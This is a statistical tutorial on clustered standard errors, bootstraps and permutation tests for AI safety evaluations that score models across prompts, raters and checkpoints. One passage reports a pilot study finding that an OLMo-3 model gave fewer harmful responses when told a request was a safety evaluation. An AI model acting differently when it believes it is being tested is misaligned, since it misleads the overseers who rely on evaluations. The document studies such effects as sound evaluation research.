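Dropping pairing would be a poor remedy. The raw differences in difficulty and severity would make the distribution of the average closer to normal, but they would also bring back the 9-point standard error.

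### Why normality usually holds

Chiang and Sasaki (2023), in *On Using The Two-Way Cluster-Robust Standard Errors*, reply that Menzel's example is exceptional. They point out that thousands of papers use these standard errors and that simulated averages are usually close to normal.

Their argument starts from the fact that we can write any interaction as a sum of products:

v = λ₁α₁γ₁ + λ₂α₂γ₂ + λ₃α₃γ₃ + …

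Here α₁ might measure hedging, α₂ the amount of technical detail and α₃ the bluntness of a refusal, with a rater's taste for each as the matching γ. The weights λ give the importance of each product. A single product is far from normal, but a sum of many similar ones is close to it. Under some further conditions, Chiang and Sasaki prove that the average is approximately normal if

Σλ⁴ / (Σλ²)²

becomes small as the data grow. With J equally important products, this ratio is 1/J. The weights matter as much as the number, because if one product accounts for 90% of the interaction's variance, the ratio is at least 0.81 no matter how many others there are.

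They simulated tables of 50 rows and 50 columns. With a single product and means of zero, the CGM intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time, and the intervals from Menzel's bootstrap were too wide. With 50 or 100 products, or with means well away from zero, CGM coverage was close to 95%.

Their advice is too optimistic for designs with few products and no row or column part. Their summary table lists CGM standard errors as acceptable for these designs if there is independent noise. But Menzel's example has such noise and is still not normal, and CGM intervals also had too little coverage in their own simulations with one product and noise.

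Whether raters' tastes have many dimensions is an empirical question. Chiang and Sasaki find many dimensions plausible for economic data, where people differ in many abilities and cultural attributes. They are similarly plausible for a varied panel of human annotators, but less so for a few judge models with similar training, because a single preference, such as one for cautious phrasing, could account for most of the models' disagreement.

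Chiang and Sasaki also note that the normal approximation tends to hold for rare yes-or-no outcomes. If harm has probability π, the standard deviation of the interaction is roughly proportional to π and that of the noise to √π. When π = 0.01, √π is 0.1, so the noise tends to outweigh the interaction, which is the non-normal part.

### Clusters that differ by design

Separate exchangeability implies that every prompt's results come from the same distribution. Prompts drawn at random from a pool satisfy this even if the pool contains both mild and extreme requests. The assumption fails if an evaluator always includes 100 jailbreaks and 100 ordinary questions, because the evaluator knows in advance that the two groups behave differently. It also fails for a panel with one strong judge and several cheap ones.

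Yap (2024), in *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering*, proves that the average is still approximately normal when clusters have different distributions. Yap replaces exchangeability with conditions on dependence and cluster size. The most important one for evaluators is that the ratio of the largest cluster's squared size to the variance of the sum of all observations must approach zero, which prevents any single cluster from dominating the result.

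In the running example, this ratio is 0.016 for prompts, 10 for raters and 40 for checkpoints. Yap gives no cut-off for a finite sample, but the theorem does not justify treating four checkpoints as a large sample. Yap's result allows for unequal clusters, but its condition also excludes Menzel's product without noise, so it does not cover the degenerate case.

For the CGM variance to be consistent, Yap also assumes that every observation has the same expected value after the regression accounts for its explanatory variables. If an intervention works better on jailbreaks than on ordinary questions, a plain average over a fixed mix of the two violates this assumption. The evaluator can instead estimate the effect separately for each group and combine the estimates in the intended proportions.

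### What an evaluator can check

The first check is whether the row or column part is clearly present. An analysis of variance on the paired differences estimates σ²(a), σ²(g) and the remaining variance, σ²(v) + σ²(e). Menzel suggests treating the table as non-degenerate if r × σ²(a) exceeds a slowly growing threshold such as log r, or if p × σ²(g) exceeds log p. These products depend on the units of the scores, so it makes sense to divide them by the remaining variance before comparing them with the thresholds.

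The table below applies this to the running example's true components. The first row uses one checkpoint. The second averages over all prompts, leaving one number for each combination of rater and checkpoint.

| Data | Row part | Threshold | Column part | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts × 8 raters | 3.8 | 2.1 | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| 8 raters × 4 checkpoints | 1.03 | 1.39 | 2.06 | 2.08 |

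The table of prompts and raters passes easily. The table of raters and checkpoints narrowly fails on both counts, but its row and column parts still supply about three quarters of the variance of its average, so the failure is a warning of degeneracy rather than proof. Components estimated from only 32 numbers would also be so imprecise that a real evaluation could fall on either side of the threshold.

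If the table fails, the evaluator can check for dependence without correlation. In Menzel's example, the differences for one prompt are uncorrelated, but their squares are usually correlated because a large α makes all the differences large in size. Clustering in the squared residuals but not in the residuals is therefore a bad sign. This check misses cases where α and γ change only in sign, as in the two-by-two table.

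To separate the interaction from noise, the evaluator needs repeated scores of the same combination and has to allow for the noise that remains after averaging them. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the paired data variance had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions, because leftover prediction noise was counted as real differences between questions. A singular value decomposition of the separated interaction table then gives the weights λ and shows whether one product dominates.

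These checks can't settle every case, because Hounyo and Lin prove that no procedure can reliably distinguish the case in which inference fails from one of the cases in which it works. When the checks give no clear answer, the evaluator can add the one-way variances without the subtraction in the CGM formula. In Menzel's example without noise, the false positive rate at the 5% level then falls to about 0.01%. But as described earlier, this doubles the variance estimate when the data have no clustering, so the evaluator would miss some interventions that work.

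## What goes wrong with few raters or checkpoints, and what works better?

Prompts are cheaper than trained raters or training runs, so many evaluations have hundreds of prompts but only a handful of raters and checkpoints. The CGM estimator measures the variation between checkpoints from one total per checkpoint. A variance estimated from G normally distributed totals has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(G − 1)), which is 10% for 200 prompts, 53% for 8 raters and 82% for 4 checkpoints. In the running example, the checkpoint term is both the largest and the least reliable.

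### Degrees of freedom

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval only if the standard error is accurate. With few clusters, the estimated standard error is sometimes much too small by chance, and an intervention that does nothing then looks effective. The t distribution allows for this with larger critical values. With one factor, G equal clusters and normal totals, the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom is exact. With several factors, the usual rule is to count the clusters in the factor that has the fewest and subtract one to get the degrees of freedom. Four checkpoints give 3 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 3.18, so the half-width of the interval in the running example grows from 6.7 to 10.9 points.

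This rule is only a convention, and MacKinnon and colleagues know of no method for calculating a better critical value under two-way clustering. In the running example with normal errors, the CGM estimator produces false positives about 11% of the time with a critical value of 1.96 and about 2% of the time with the rule's 3.18. The rule overcorrects here because its degrees of freedom would suit a variance that came entirely from four checkpoint totals, but prompts and raters supply nearly half of it. Satterthwaite's approximation, which many mixed-model programs offer, accounts for the degrees of freedom of each source separately. It gives about 8 degrees of freedom in this example and a half-width of 7.9 points, but it relies on variance components that are estimated badly from four checkpoints. The rule can also be too lenient, as in the 10 by 10 arrays of Cameron, Gelbach and Miller,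 where it still produced 13% false positives.

The next table shows what additional checkpoints are worth in the running example, with 200 prompts and 8 raters throughout.

| Checkpoints | True standard error (points) | Critical value | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 12.71 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 4.30 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.18 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.78 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 2.36 | 6.9 |

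Going from two checkpoints to eight lowers the standard error by only a third, but it makes the interval eight times narrower.

### Why a single checkpoint or judge says nothing about the others

Suppose the evaluation has only one checkpoint. Its cluster contains all N observations, so its total is the sum of all the residuals. Since residuals are deviations from the overall average ȳ,

Σûᵢ = Σyᵢ − Nȳ = 0

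and therefore V(C) = 0²/N² = 0, whatever the data.

Clustering on prompts and raters as well doesn't help. With one checkpoint, the clusters that share a prompt and a checkpoint are simply the prompt clusters, so V(PC) = V(P). In the same way, V(RC) = V(R) and V(PRC) = V(PR). The seven-term formula becomes

V(P) + V(R) + 0 − V(PR) − V(P) − V(R) + V(PR) = 0

The direct sum over pairs gives the same answer. Every pair shares the checkpoint, so the sum keeps every product and is always zero. The small-sample factor G/(G − 1) can't correct the estimate because its denominator is zero here. The result also holds for regressions, because least squares makes Σxᵢûᵢ zero for every explanatory variable, and logistic regression does the same with yᵢ − pᵢ in place of ûᵢ.

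This zero reflects a lack of information, not evidence that checkpoints are alike. The same proof applies to a single judge. Analysts usually drop the factor and get a sensible-looking standard error, but the result then applies only to that checkpoint or judge. A wider claim requires more checkpoints or judges, or a variance component estimated in another study.

The problem is harder to notice when a training evaluation compares one run of a new method with ten control runs, because eleven clusters look adequate. The regression fits the treated arm's average exactly, so the only treated run's residuals sum to zero and add nothing to the estimated variance. If runs have standard deviation σ, the true standard error of the difference is σ√(1 + 1/10) = 1.05σ, while the clustered estimate is about 0.31σ. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered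 Regression Models*, list two situations in which clustered tests can produce extreme numbers of false positives. Either only a few clusters are treated, as here, or a few clusters are much larger than the rest.

### Repairing negative and tiny variances

With few clusters, the CGM variance estimate can be negative or just above zero. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller suggested an *eigenvalue adjustment* for regressions with several coefficients. The software decomposes the variance matrix into UΛU′, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, replaces any negative eigenvalue with zero, and multiplies the matrices back together. This assumes that the negative values are sampling error.

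The adjustment does not help with a plain average. The variance is then a single number, which is its own eigenvalue, so the adjustment changes a negative estimate to zero and the t statistic becomes infinite. For regressions, MacKinnon and colleagues object that the adjustment can change every standard error, including those that had no problem. It can also make a coefficient's standard error depend on how the analyst codes the other variables.

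A second repair leaves out the subtraction and adds up the one-way variances, so the result can't be negative. MacKinnon and colleagues prove that, with two factors, the sum is consistent if observations are correlated within at least one factor, because the omitted term then becomes negligible as the number of clusters grows. If observations are independent, or correlated only within combinations of the two factors, the sum is twice the true variance, and a test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of only 0.56% in large samples. With three factors and independent data, the sum is three times the true variance and the rate falls to 0.07%.

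For a balanced evaluation with few checkpoints, this estimator performs better than its reputation suggests. In the running example, the three one-way variances add up to 12.5 squared points on average, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The true value is 3.4, and the CGM estimator gives 3.1. When the example also includes errors for pairs of factors, the sum gives a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with a true value of 4.0. For an average from a balanced design with random factors and no negative variance components, the expected sum is never below the true variance, a guarantee that the CGM estimator lacks.

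MacKinnon and colleagues propose a third repair, the *largest-standard-error rule*, which is to calculate the two-way standard error and both one-way standard errors and use the largest. With three factors, the natural extension also includes the two-way versions. The rule assumes that observations in the same cluster are positively correlated. If so, the two-way standard error should be the largest in big samples, and when it isn't, chance has probably made it too small. The rule therefore also catches positive variances that are misleadingly close to zero, and it has no drawback when there are many clusters. In simulations with 15 by 12 clusters and independent errors, the usual two-way variance was negative in 2.6% of samples, and the rule removed many false positives. It made little difference once the errors were clearly correlated within clusters.

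### The cluster jackknife

A *jackknife* estimates uncertainty by leaving out part of the data at a time. For prompts, the analyst removes one prompt with all its scores, recalculates the effect, and repeats this for every prompt. If β̂ is the full estimate and β̂(g) the estimate without cluster g, the jackknife variance is

V = ((G − 1)/G) × Σ(β̂(g) − β̂)²

MacKinnon and colleagues' two-way version does this for each factor and for their combinations, then adds and subtracts the results as in the CGM formula. It needs the same assumption about the errors and uses the same t critical values.

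The jackknife helps with uneven data. Least squares fits large or unusual clusters closely, which makes their residuals too small, and the usual formula uses those residuals without correcting them. The jackknife measures a cluster's influence more accurately because it uses an estimate that wasn't fitted to that cluster. Two-way clustering makes the usual downward bias in the variance estimate worse. The one-way terms come from few clusters and tend to be too small, but the subtracted term comes from many clusters and is nearly right, so the resulting variance estimate can be far too low.

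To test this, MacKinnon and colleagues added an invented variable that resembled the minimum wage to data on the earnings of 28,599 young immigrant men in Canada. They clustered on 12 years and 10 provinces, which ranged from 163 to 6,554 observations. The table shows how often the invented variable was statistically significant at the 5% level in 100,000 such regressions.

| Standard errors | Usual | Jackknife |
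|---|---|---|
| Clustered on province | 30.2% | 9.0% |
| Two-way | 24.3% | 6.5% |
| Two-way, largest-standard-error rule | 23.2% | 5.7% |
| Sum of one-way variances | 14.5% | 2.5% |

The jackknife removed most of the false positives, and the largest-standard-error rule removed a few more. With these standard errors, the p-value for the real minimum wage rose from 0.014 to 0.081. In further simulations with 10 by 8 to 45 by 36 clusters, the jackknife's false positive rate stayed close to 5% even when cluster sizes varied widely, while the usual estimator got steadily worse.

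These results don't carry over to the running example. When all clusters have the same size, removing cluster g changes the average by (ȳ − ȳ(g))/(G − 1), where ȳ(g) is that cluster's own average. Inserting this into the jackknife formula gives

V = Σ(ȳ(g) − ȳ)² / (G(G − 1))

which is exactly the one-way variance with its small-sample factor. In a balanced evaluation, the jackknife therefore produces the same 3.1 points as the CGM estimator. An evaluator needs it when some raters score far more responses than others, or when the regression includes explanatory variables.

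A quick check is to compute each cluster's *leverage*, which for a plain average is its share of the observations. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest that twice the average leverage is probably harmless but five times is probably not. With 20 raters, a rater with five times the average leverage would have supplied a quarter of all scores.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

A *bootstrap* replaces the table of critical values with simulated data. The wild cluster bootstrap works as follows for an average difference:

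1. Calculate the t statistic from the real data, using the CGM standard error.
2. Impose the hypothesis of no effect. The residuals are then the differences themselves.
3. Choose one factor, such as raters. For each rater, draw +1 or −1 at random and multiply all of that rater's residuals by it.
4. Calculate the t statistic from the new data in the same way.
5. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated t statistics at least as far from zero as the real one.

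Flipping a rater's signs together preserves the correlation within that rater's scores but destroys much of the correlation within prompts and checkpoints. The method can still work because it compares t statistics. If the CGM standard error is too small in the real data, it is likely to be too small in the simulated data for similar reasons.

For two factors, MacKinnon and colleagues prove that the test is valid in large samples if observations are correlated within the chosen factor. The proof assumes separate exchangeability and growing numbers of clusters in both factors. If the correlation exists only in the other factor, the test is not exactly valid. In simulations with 10 to 80 clusters per factor, the version described here usually had a false positive rate much closer to 5% than t critical values did. Modest evidence favored choosing the factor with fewer clusters, unless the other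 has much more correlation. Applying the bootstrap to the sum of one-way variances usually produced too many false positives. In the later jackknife paper, however, MacKinnon and colleagues say that no existing version of the bootstrap is theoretically satisfactory, and they recommend the jackknife with t critical values for now.

Four checkpoints are too few for this method. They allow only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of signs, and two of these, all plus and all minus, reproduce the absolute value of the observed t statistic. So the p-value can't fall below 2/16 = 12.5%, however large the effect. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six clusters, which lower the limit to 2/64 = 3.1%. Flipping signs by rater instead gives enough patterns, since there are 8 raters, but it breaks up the correlation within checkpoints, which contribute more of the variance. Weights with more than two values avoid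 the limit on the p-value but add no information about checkpoints.

### The pigeonhole bootstrap

The *pigeonhole bootstrap*, which the statistician Art Owen described in 2007, resamples every factor. The evaluator draws 200 prompts, 8 raters and 4 checkpoints with replacement from the original 200, 8 and 4, and keeps the scores for each combination drawn. If a prompt is drawn twice, a rater three times and a checkpoint once, the score they share counts six times. The variance of the average score across many such draws estimates the variance of the original average. The method assumes that the levels of each factor are independent draws from a population, but it doesn't require normal errors or equal variances.

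Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling scheme exactly reproduces the variance of an average in a crossed design, even under the simplest random-effects model. The pigeonhole bootstrap gets the main contributions of the factors right when they have many levels, but it inflates the contribution of independent noise to about three times its true size with two factors and about seven times with three. This noise adds little to the variance of the average in a large crossed evaluation, so the bootstrap estimate is usually only slightly conservative.

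Having few levels causes the opposite error. Drawing G levels with replacement recovers, on average, only (G − 1)/G of the variance between them, or three quarters for four checkpoints. In the running example, the two errors happen to cancel, so the bootstrap standard error averages 3.4 points, the true value. The estimate from a single evaluation can still be far off because it is based on only four checkpoints.

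*The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (Kotte, 2026) uses a two-way bootstrap with even fewer levels. It resamples both test sentences and three training seeds to compare how well different second models help flag the errors of a model that labels words. Resampling three seeds recovers two thirds of the variance between seeds, and one draw in nine contains the same seed three times. As a sensible safeguard, Kotte also calculated t intervals from the three seeds, and 12 of 18 planned comparisons were significant by both methods.

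### A permutation test that needs no large sample

All the methods above rely on approximations that improve with the number of clusters. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (Guo, Toulis and Wang, 2026) gives a test whose false positive rate is at most the stated level for any number of clusters. The test requires that, given the explanatory variables, reordering the rows or the columns of the table of errors doesn't change the table's distribution. It doesn't require normal errors or independence between different rows and columns. The basic test doesn't allow the spread of the errors to depend on the explanatory variables, but the paper offers an extension for that case.

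The test has three steps:

1. Choose a set of K reorderings of the rows and columns. For each one, transform the data so that the other explanatory variables drop out both before and after the reordering.
2. Calculate the test statistic on the real outcomes under each transformation, and keep the smallest value. This makes the test slightly conservative but ensures that it remains valid.
3. Calculate the statistic for each reordered set of outcomes. The p-value is (1 + the number of these at least as large as the real one)/(1 + K).

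Reordering works only if the variable of interest differs between rows or columns. It can't test the running example's average of paired differences, because an average is the same in any order. The closest equivalent is flipping the signs of all of a checkpoint's differences together. This test requires errors that are symmetric around zero, and its minimum p-value is also 12.5%.

The test suits comparisons of training methods much better, because each run belongs to one arm. If an intercept is the only other term in the regression, the procedure reduces to shuffling the labels "new method" and "control" among the runs. With four runs per arm, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/70 = 2.9%. With three per arm, it is 2/20 = 10%, which can't be significant at the 5% level. A test of this kind therefore needs at least four runs per arm, however many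 prompts the evaluation has. The shuffle also assumes that a method with no effect on the average leaves the spread between runs unchanged, which may not hold if the new method makes training less stable.

### Rare harms and small prompt sets

An evaluation can also have too few prompt clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but are generally far too narrow on small, specialized ones. They recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points.

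If a harm is rare and none of 50 responses shows it, the usual standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, whereas an exact binomial interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. But exact intervals assume independent responses, and responses to the same prompt may not be independent. If 20 prompts with 84 responses each produce no harm, treating all 1,680 responses as independent gives an upper limit of 0.2%, while treating each prompt as one observation gives 16.8%. The higher limit is the defensible one for a claim about prompts in general.

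Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a pilot of this size to test whether the later stages of training change how a model reacts to being told that a request is part of a safety evaluation. They gave 20 prompts, each in two wordings and three framings, to two versions of the OLMo-3 model and generated seven responses per combination, for 84 responses per prompt. Using a logistic regression clustered on prompts, they found such a change for harmful responses (p = 0.025) and a borderline one for refusals (p = 0.050).

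They then resampled whole prompts 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's responses together, and recalculated the t statistic. The p-value for refusals was almost unchanged at 0.062, but the one for harm rose from 0.025 to 0.18. Burnat and Davidson attribute this rise to resamples with almost no harmful responses, which make the standard error unstable. The coefficient kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples, and they keep 0.025 as their main result.

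Their diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't justify trusting the p-value of 0.025. That value comes from the same kind of standard error, calculated once from 20 prompts with rare harms. Using a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution would alone raise it to about 0.037. In the fully trained model, a single prompt produced 29 of the 48 harmful responses, so the result depends heavily on whether that prompt is in the sample. It would be safer to call the harm result suggestive.

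Rare harms provide little information, as a simpler comparison in the pilot shows. The fully trained model gave fewer harmful responses when the request was framed as an evaluation than when it was framed as real use (p = 0.024). Fourteen of the 20 prompts showed no difference, and the other six all differed in the same direction. Six prompts allow 64 patterns of signs, so an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/64 = 0.031. The reported value must therefore come from a large-sample approximation.

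None of these p-values accounts for variation between judges, because one judge model scored every response. Burnat and Davidson repeated the scoring with a second judge. Three of four models from other families or of other sizes differed significantly from OLMo-3 in how the evaluation framing affected harm when the first judge scored the responses, but only one did with the second judge.

### Which method to use

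Every row of the table except the last is for analyses of paired differences. The boundaries are rough because uneven clusters and rare harms both reduce the amount of information.

| Prompts | Raters | Checkpoints | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred or more | Fixed | Fixed | One-way clustering on prompts |
| About 20 to 200, or rare harms | Fixed | Fixed | One average per prompt, with t critical values and a sign-flip test; exact interval if no prompt produces harm |
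| A few hundred or more | 25 or more | 25 or more | CGM with the largest-standard-error rule and t critical values |
| A few hundred or more | 10 to 24 | 10 or more, or fixed | As above, with the jackknife if clusters are uneven; wild cluster bootstrap as a check |
| A few hundred or more | 3 to 9 | 3 to 9 | Sum of one-way variances, or a random-effects model, with t critical values; also report the effect for each rater and checkpoint |
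| Any number | 2 of either | 2 of either | Treat the factor with two levels as fixed and report both results |
| Any number | 1 of either | 1 of either | Limit the claim to that rater or checkpoint, or borrow a variance component |
| Any number, the same for all runs | Fixed, scoring both arms | At least 4 training runs per arm | Permutation test on the run labels |

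## Does the correction stay valid when the same clusters recur across many comparisons?

The methods so far give one interval for one comparison, but the running example has 12 interventions that share the same 200 prompts, 8 raters and 4 checkpoints. The correction stays valid for each intervention taken alone, provided the evaluator chose the interventions before seeing any results. Each intervention's interval depends only on its own scores and the control's, so testing the other eleven on the same prompts can't change its coverage.

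Statements that combine comparisons, such as "these interventions work on average" or "intervention 3 beats intervention 7", also depend on the covariances between the estimated effects, which separate analyses don't provide. Adding interventions doesn't make up for having too few clusters. A thirteenth intervention would add 6,400 scores, but the evaluation would still have only four checkpoints.

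### Why effects measured against one control are correlated

The same problem arises in medical trials that compare several treatments with one control group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* considers a drug and an implanted device, both tested against the same placebo patients. If those patients happen to do badly, both treatments look better than they are.

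Let T₁ and T₂ be the average scores under two interventions and T₀ the average under the control. The estimated effects are T₁ − T₀ and T₂ − T₀. Suppose the three averages have independent errors with the same variance v. Each effect then has variance 2v. The only error that the two effects share is the one in T₀, so their covariance is v, and their correlation is

v/2v = 1/2

If the control group is k times as large as each treatment group, its variance is v/k and the correlation is 1/(1 + k). *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* checked a formula of this kind by simulation. The correlation was 0.33 when the control group was twice the size of each treatment group, 0.50 when the groups were equal in size and 0.66 when the control group was half the size. The correlation also fell when the second treatment joined the trial later, because the two comparisons then shared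 fewer control patients.

In a safety evaluation, the arms also share prompts, raters and checkpoints. Pairing removes the effects that these add equally to every condition, so T₀ contains only effects specific to the control, such as one rater's dislike of how the unmodified model refuses. These remaining effects influence all 12 comparisons.

Generating new control responses for each comparison therefore barely lowers the correlation. A second control group in a trial consists of new patients, but new control responses in the running example would still come from the same checkpoints, answer the same prompts and go to the same raters. Only the remainder would be new, and it supplies 0.4 of the 11.8 squared points of variance in each effect, so the correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.48.

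The correlation is higher when interventions resemble each other. Two versions of one system prompt may fail on the same prompts, please the same raters and work best on the same checkpoint. If the errors in T₁ and T₂ have correlation r with each other and none with the error in T₀, the covariance of the effects is v + rv and their correlation is

(1 + r)/2

With r = 0.5 for the prompt, rater and checkpoint errors, the correlation between two effects in the running example is 0.74. The correlation drops below 1/2 if r is negative, which might happen when one intervention makes responses longer, another makes them shorter, and raters disagree about which is better.

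### One regression for all comparisons

The CGM estimator can supply the covariances if we put all the scores into one regression. The 13 conditions (12 interventions and the control) give 83,200 scores. We regress the score on an intercept and one indicator per intervention:

score = a + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + … + β₁₂D₁₂ + error

Dₖ equals 1 for scores under intervention k and 0 otherwise. The intercept is the control's average score, and βₖ is the effect of intervention k. Each prompt, rater and checkpoint has the same label in all 13 conditions.

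Cameron and colleagues define their estimator as a matrix for all coefficients at once, so no new theory is needed to compute it. Here the part for the 12 effects has 12 variances on its diagonal and 66 distinct covariances off it. When every combination has a score, each variance is the same as in a separate analysis of that comparison, apart from a tiny difference in the small-sample factor. The covariance of effects 1 and 2 is

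(1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ û₁ᵢû₂ⱼ × 1[i and j share any cluster]

where N is 6,400, û₁ᵢ is the residual of paired difference i for intervention 1, and û₂ⱼ is the residual of paired difference j for intervention 2. The seven-term formula still works. We multiply the two interventions' totals for each cluster where we would otherwise square one total.

The table adds a second intervention, B, to the earlier example with three prompts and two raters. As before, the entries are deviations of the paired differences from their average.

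| | A, rater 1 | A, rater 2 | A, total | B, rater 1 | B, rater 2 | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 3 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The products of the prompt totals sum to 4 + 0 + 8 = 12, those of the rater totals to 9 + 9 = 18, and those of the individual entries to 12. Without small-sample factors, the covariance is (12 + 18 − 12)/36 = 0.50. The variances are 0.78 for A and 0.39 for B, so the estimated correlation is 0.91. The difference between the two effects has variance

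0.78 + 0.39 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.17

and a standard error of 0.41.

The same calculation covers the reused control responses. Two differences that contain the same control response always share a prompt and a checkpoint, so the estimator already keeps their product. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a separate cluster for control responses. But if the evaluator treats prompts, raters and checkpoints all as fixed, the response becomes the cluster, and each control response needs the same cluster label in every comparison.

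A common mistake is to relabel clusters within each comparison, so that prompt 17 in comparison 1 and prompt 17 in comparison 2 count as different prompts. Software that numbers clusters separately in each data file can do this without the analyst noticing. Each effect keeps its correct variance, but every covariance between effects becomes zero. In the small example, the standard error of the difference between A and B would rise from 0.41 to 1.08.

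Relabelling also inflates the number of clusters. The running example would seem to have 2,400 prompts, 96 raters and 48 checkpoints, and the usual rule would give a critical value of 2.01 instead of 3.18, the correct value for four checkpoints. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that clustering at too fine a level, as this does, usually leads to serious over-rejection. The problem gets worse as observations accumulate while the number of real clusters stays the same, as happens when an evaluator adds interventions.

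In a stack of paired differences, the last of the seven terms has to cluster on the combination of prompt, rater and checkpoint, because each combination holds 12 related rows. With only one comparison, each combination holds a single difference, so many analysts compute this term with ordinary robust standard errors, which treat every row as its own cluster.

### How far to trust the covariances

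Tian, Liu and colleagues provide theory for several effects that share a baseline in *Causal inference in two-sided randomization designs* (2026). They study markets where a company randomly assigns buyers and, independently, sellers to a treatment. Each buyer–seller pair falls into one of four conditions, and three of the effects subtract the average of the same untreated condition. An evaluator could create the same structure by randomly assigning prompts to a new system prompt or the control and, independently, raters to one of two rubrics.

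Tian and colleagues prove that the four averages are jointly normal in large samples and that the two-way clustered covariance matrix from a single regression is conservative, so it supports valid tests of any combination of the effects. This guarantee assumes two independent randomizations in a fixed population. Xu and Yap show that the CGM variance can be too small when the clusters are also sampled.

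One condition matters especially for evaluations with many similar interventions. No combination of the averages must have a buyer and seller variance that vanishes faster than the rest, which extends the earlier warning about the degenerate case to several effects. For example, the effects of two system prompt wordings relative to the control may each vary clearly across prompts and raters, while the average difference between the wordings hardly varies from one prompt or rater to another. An evaluator who wants to compare the two wordings should therefore repeat the earlier checks on that difference, even if both comparisons with the control passed.

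With few clusters, the estimated covariances are also very imprecise. If two interventions have unrelated, normally distributed checkpoint errors, the correlation computed from four checkpoints is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1. The subtraction in the CGM formula can also produce impossible values. If B's deviations in the small table were 2 and 2 for the first prompt, 1 and −1 for the second, and −1 and −3 for the third, the estimated correlation between A and B would be 1.01.

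Evaluators with a single question don't need the matrix. To compare interventions 3 and 7, they can subtract one score from the other for each combination of prompt, rater and checkpoint, then analyse the 6,400 differences as one comparison. To estimate the average of all 12 effects, they can first average the 12 paired differences within each combination. With complete data, this gives the same variance as the stacked regression, and repairs such as the largest-standard-error rule apply directly.

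### What a correlation of one half does to 12 effects

The average of 12 effects with equal variances and correlation 0.5 has variance

(variance of one effect/12) × (1 + 11 × 0.5)

The bracketed term is the design effect again, with comparisons in place of observations. Its square root is 2.55, so the standard error of the average is 2.55 times what it would be if the comparisons were independent. In the running example, each effect has a standard error of 3.4 points and their average has one of 2.5 points, compared with 1.0 under independence. If none of the interventions had any effect, a test using the 1.0-point standard error would find the average effect significant 44% of the time. Testing more interventions barely reduces the standard error of the average, because all the comparisons share the control's error. Even with an unlimited number of interventions, it would be 2.4 points.

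For differences between interventions, however, ignoring the covariance overstates the standard error, because the error in the shared control cancels when one effect is subtracted from another. The difference between two effects has a standard error of 3.4 points, but an analyst who ignored the covariance would report 4.9. Ignoring the dependence makes the interventions look more reliable as a group than they are, and harder to tell apart.

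The correlation also makes the 12 separate intervals tend to miss together. Each 95% interval misses in 5% of repetitions of the whole evaluation, but the share of intervals that miss in any one repetition can be far from 5%. In the simple model above, all 12 effects share the control's error, which has a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The table shows how different values of that error affect the intervals, assuming normal errors and correct standard errors.

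| Shared error (standard deviations) | Shift in all 12 effects (points) | Intervals that miss | Expected misses out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.8% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 22% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 59% | 7.1 |

Most evaluations therefore have a miss rate below 5%, and a few have a much higher one. An evaluator can't tell from the results which kind they have. If the control looks unusually harmful on these prompts, all 12 interventions look better than they are, and their agreement may seem reassuring. A laboratory that uses one benchmark and one set of control responses for years sees the results in only one row of the table.

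### Why repeating a study on the same prompts is weak evidence

If an intervention looks effective and another team repeats the evaluation, how much the second result adds depends on which clusters that team replaces. The next table uses the running example's variances. Its last column gives the rough chance that an intervention with no effect, but which was significant at the 5% level in the original study, is significant in the same direction in the repeat.

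| What is new in the repeat | Correlation between the two estimates | Standard error of their average (points) | False positives that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses and scores | 0.97 | 3.4 | 3 in 4 |
| Also the prompts | 0.80 | 3.3 | 2 in 5 |
| Also the raters | 0.53 | 3.0 | 1 in 5 |
| Also the checkpoints | 0 | 2.4 | 1 in 40 |

If only the responses and scores are new, the two estimates typically differ by less than a point, although both may be seven points from the truth. Such a repeat still helps find bugs and measure the randomness of generation. It is also a proper replication if the claim concerns only these prompts, raters and checkpoints, but it provides almost no evidence about others. New prompts alone add little, because the same eight raters and four checkpoints remain.

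A preregistered follow-up to Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested whether stronger instructions to check for bias or misconceptions change a model's answers. It was meant to use a fresh sample of test items, but all 600 items, 300 from each of two benchmarks, were already in the main study, and the six models were the same. Gringras discloses the overlap and presents the follow-up as descriptive.

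### Why joint tests fail with few clusters

An evaluator may want to test whether all 12 effects are zero. The standard joint test computes the Wald statistic

W = b′V⁻¹b

where b lists the estimated effects and V is their covariance matrix. W also equals the largest squared t statistic that any weighted combination of the effects can produce. It therefore searches for combinations with small estimated variances, and with few clusters some of those variances are far too small.

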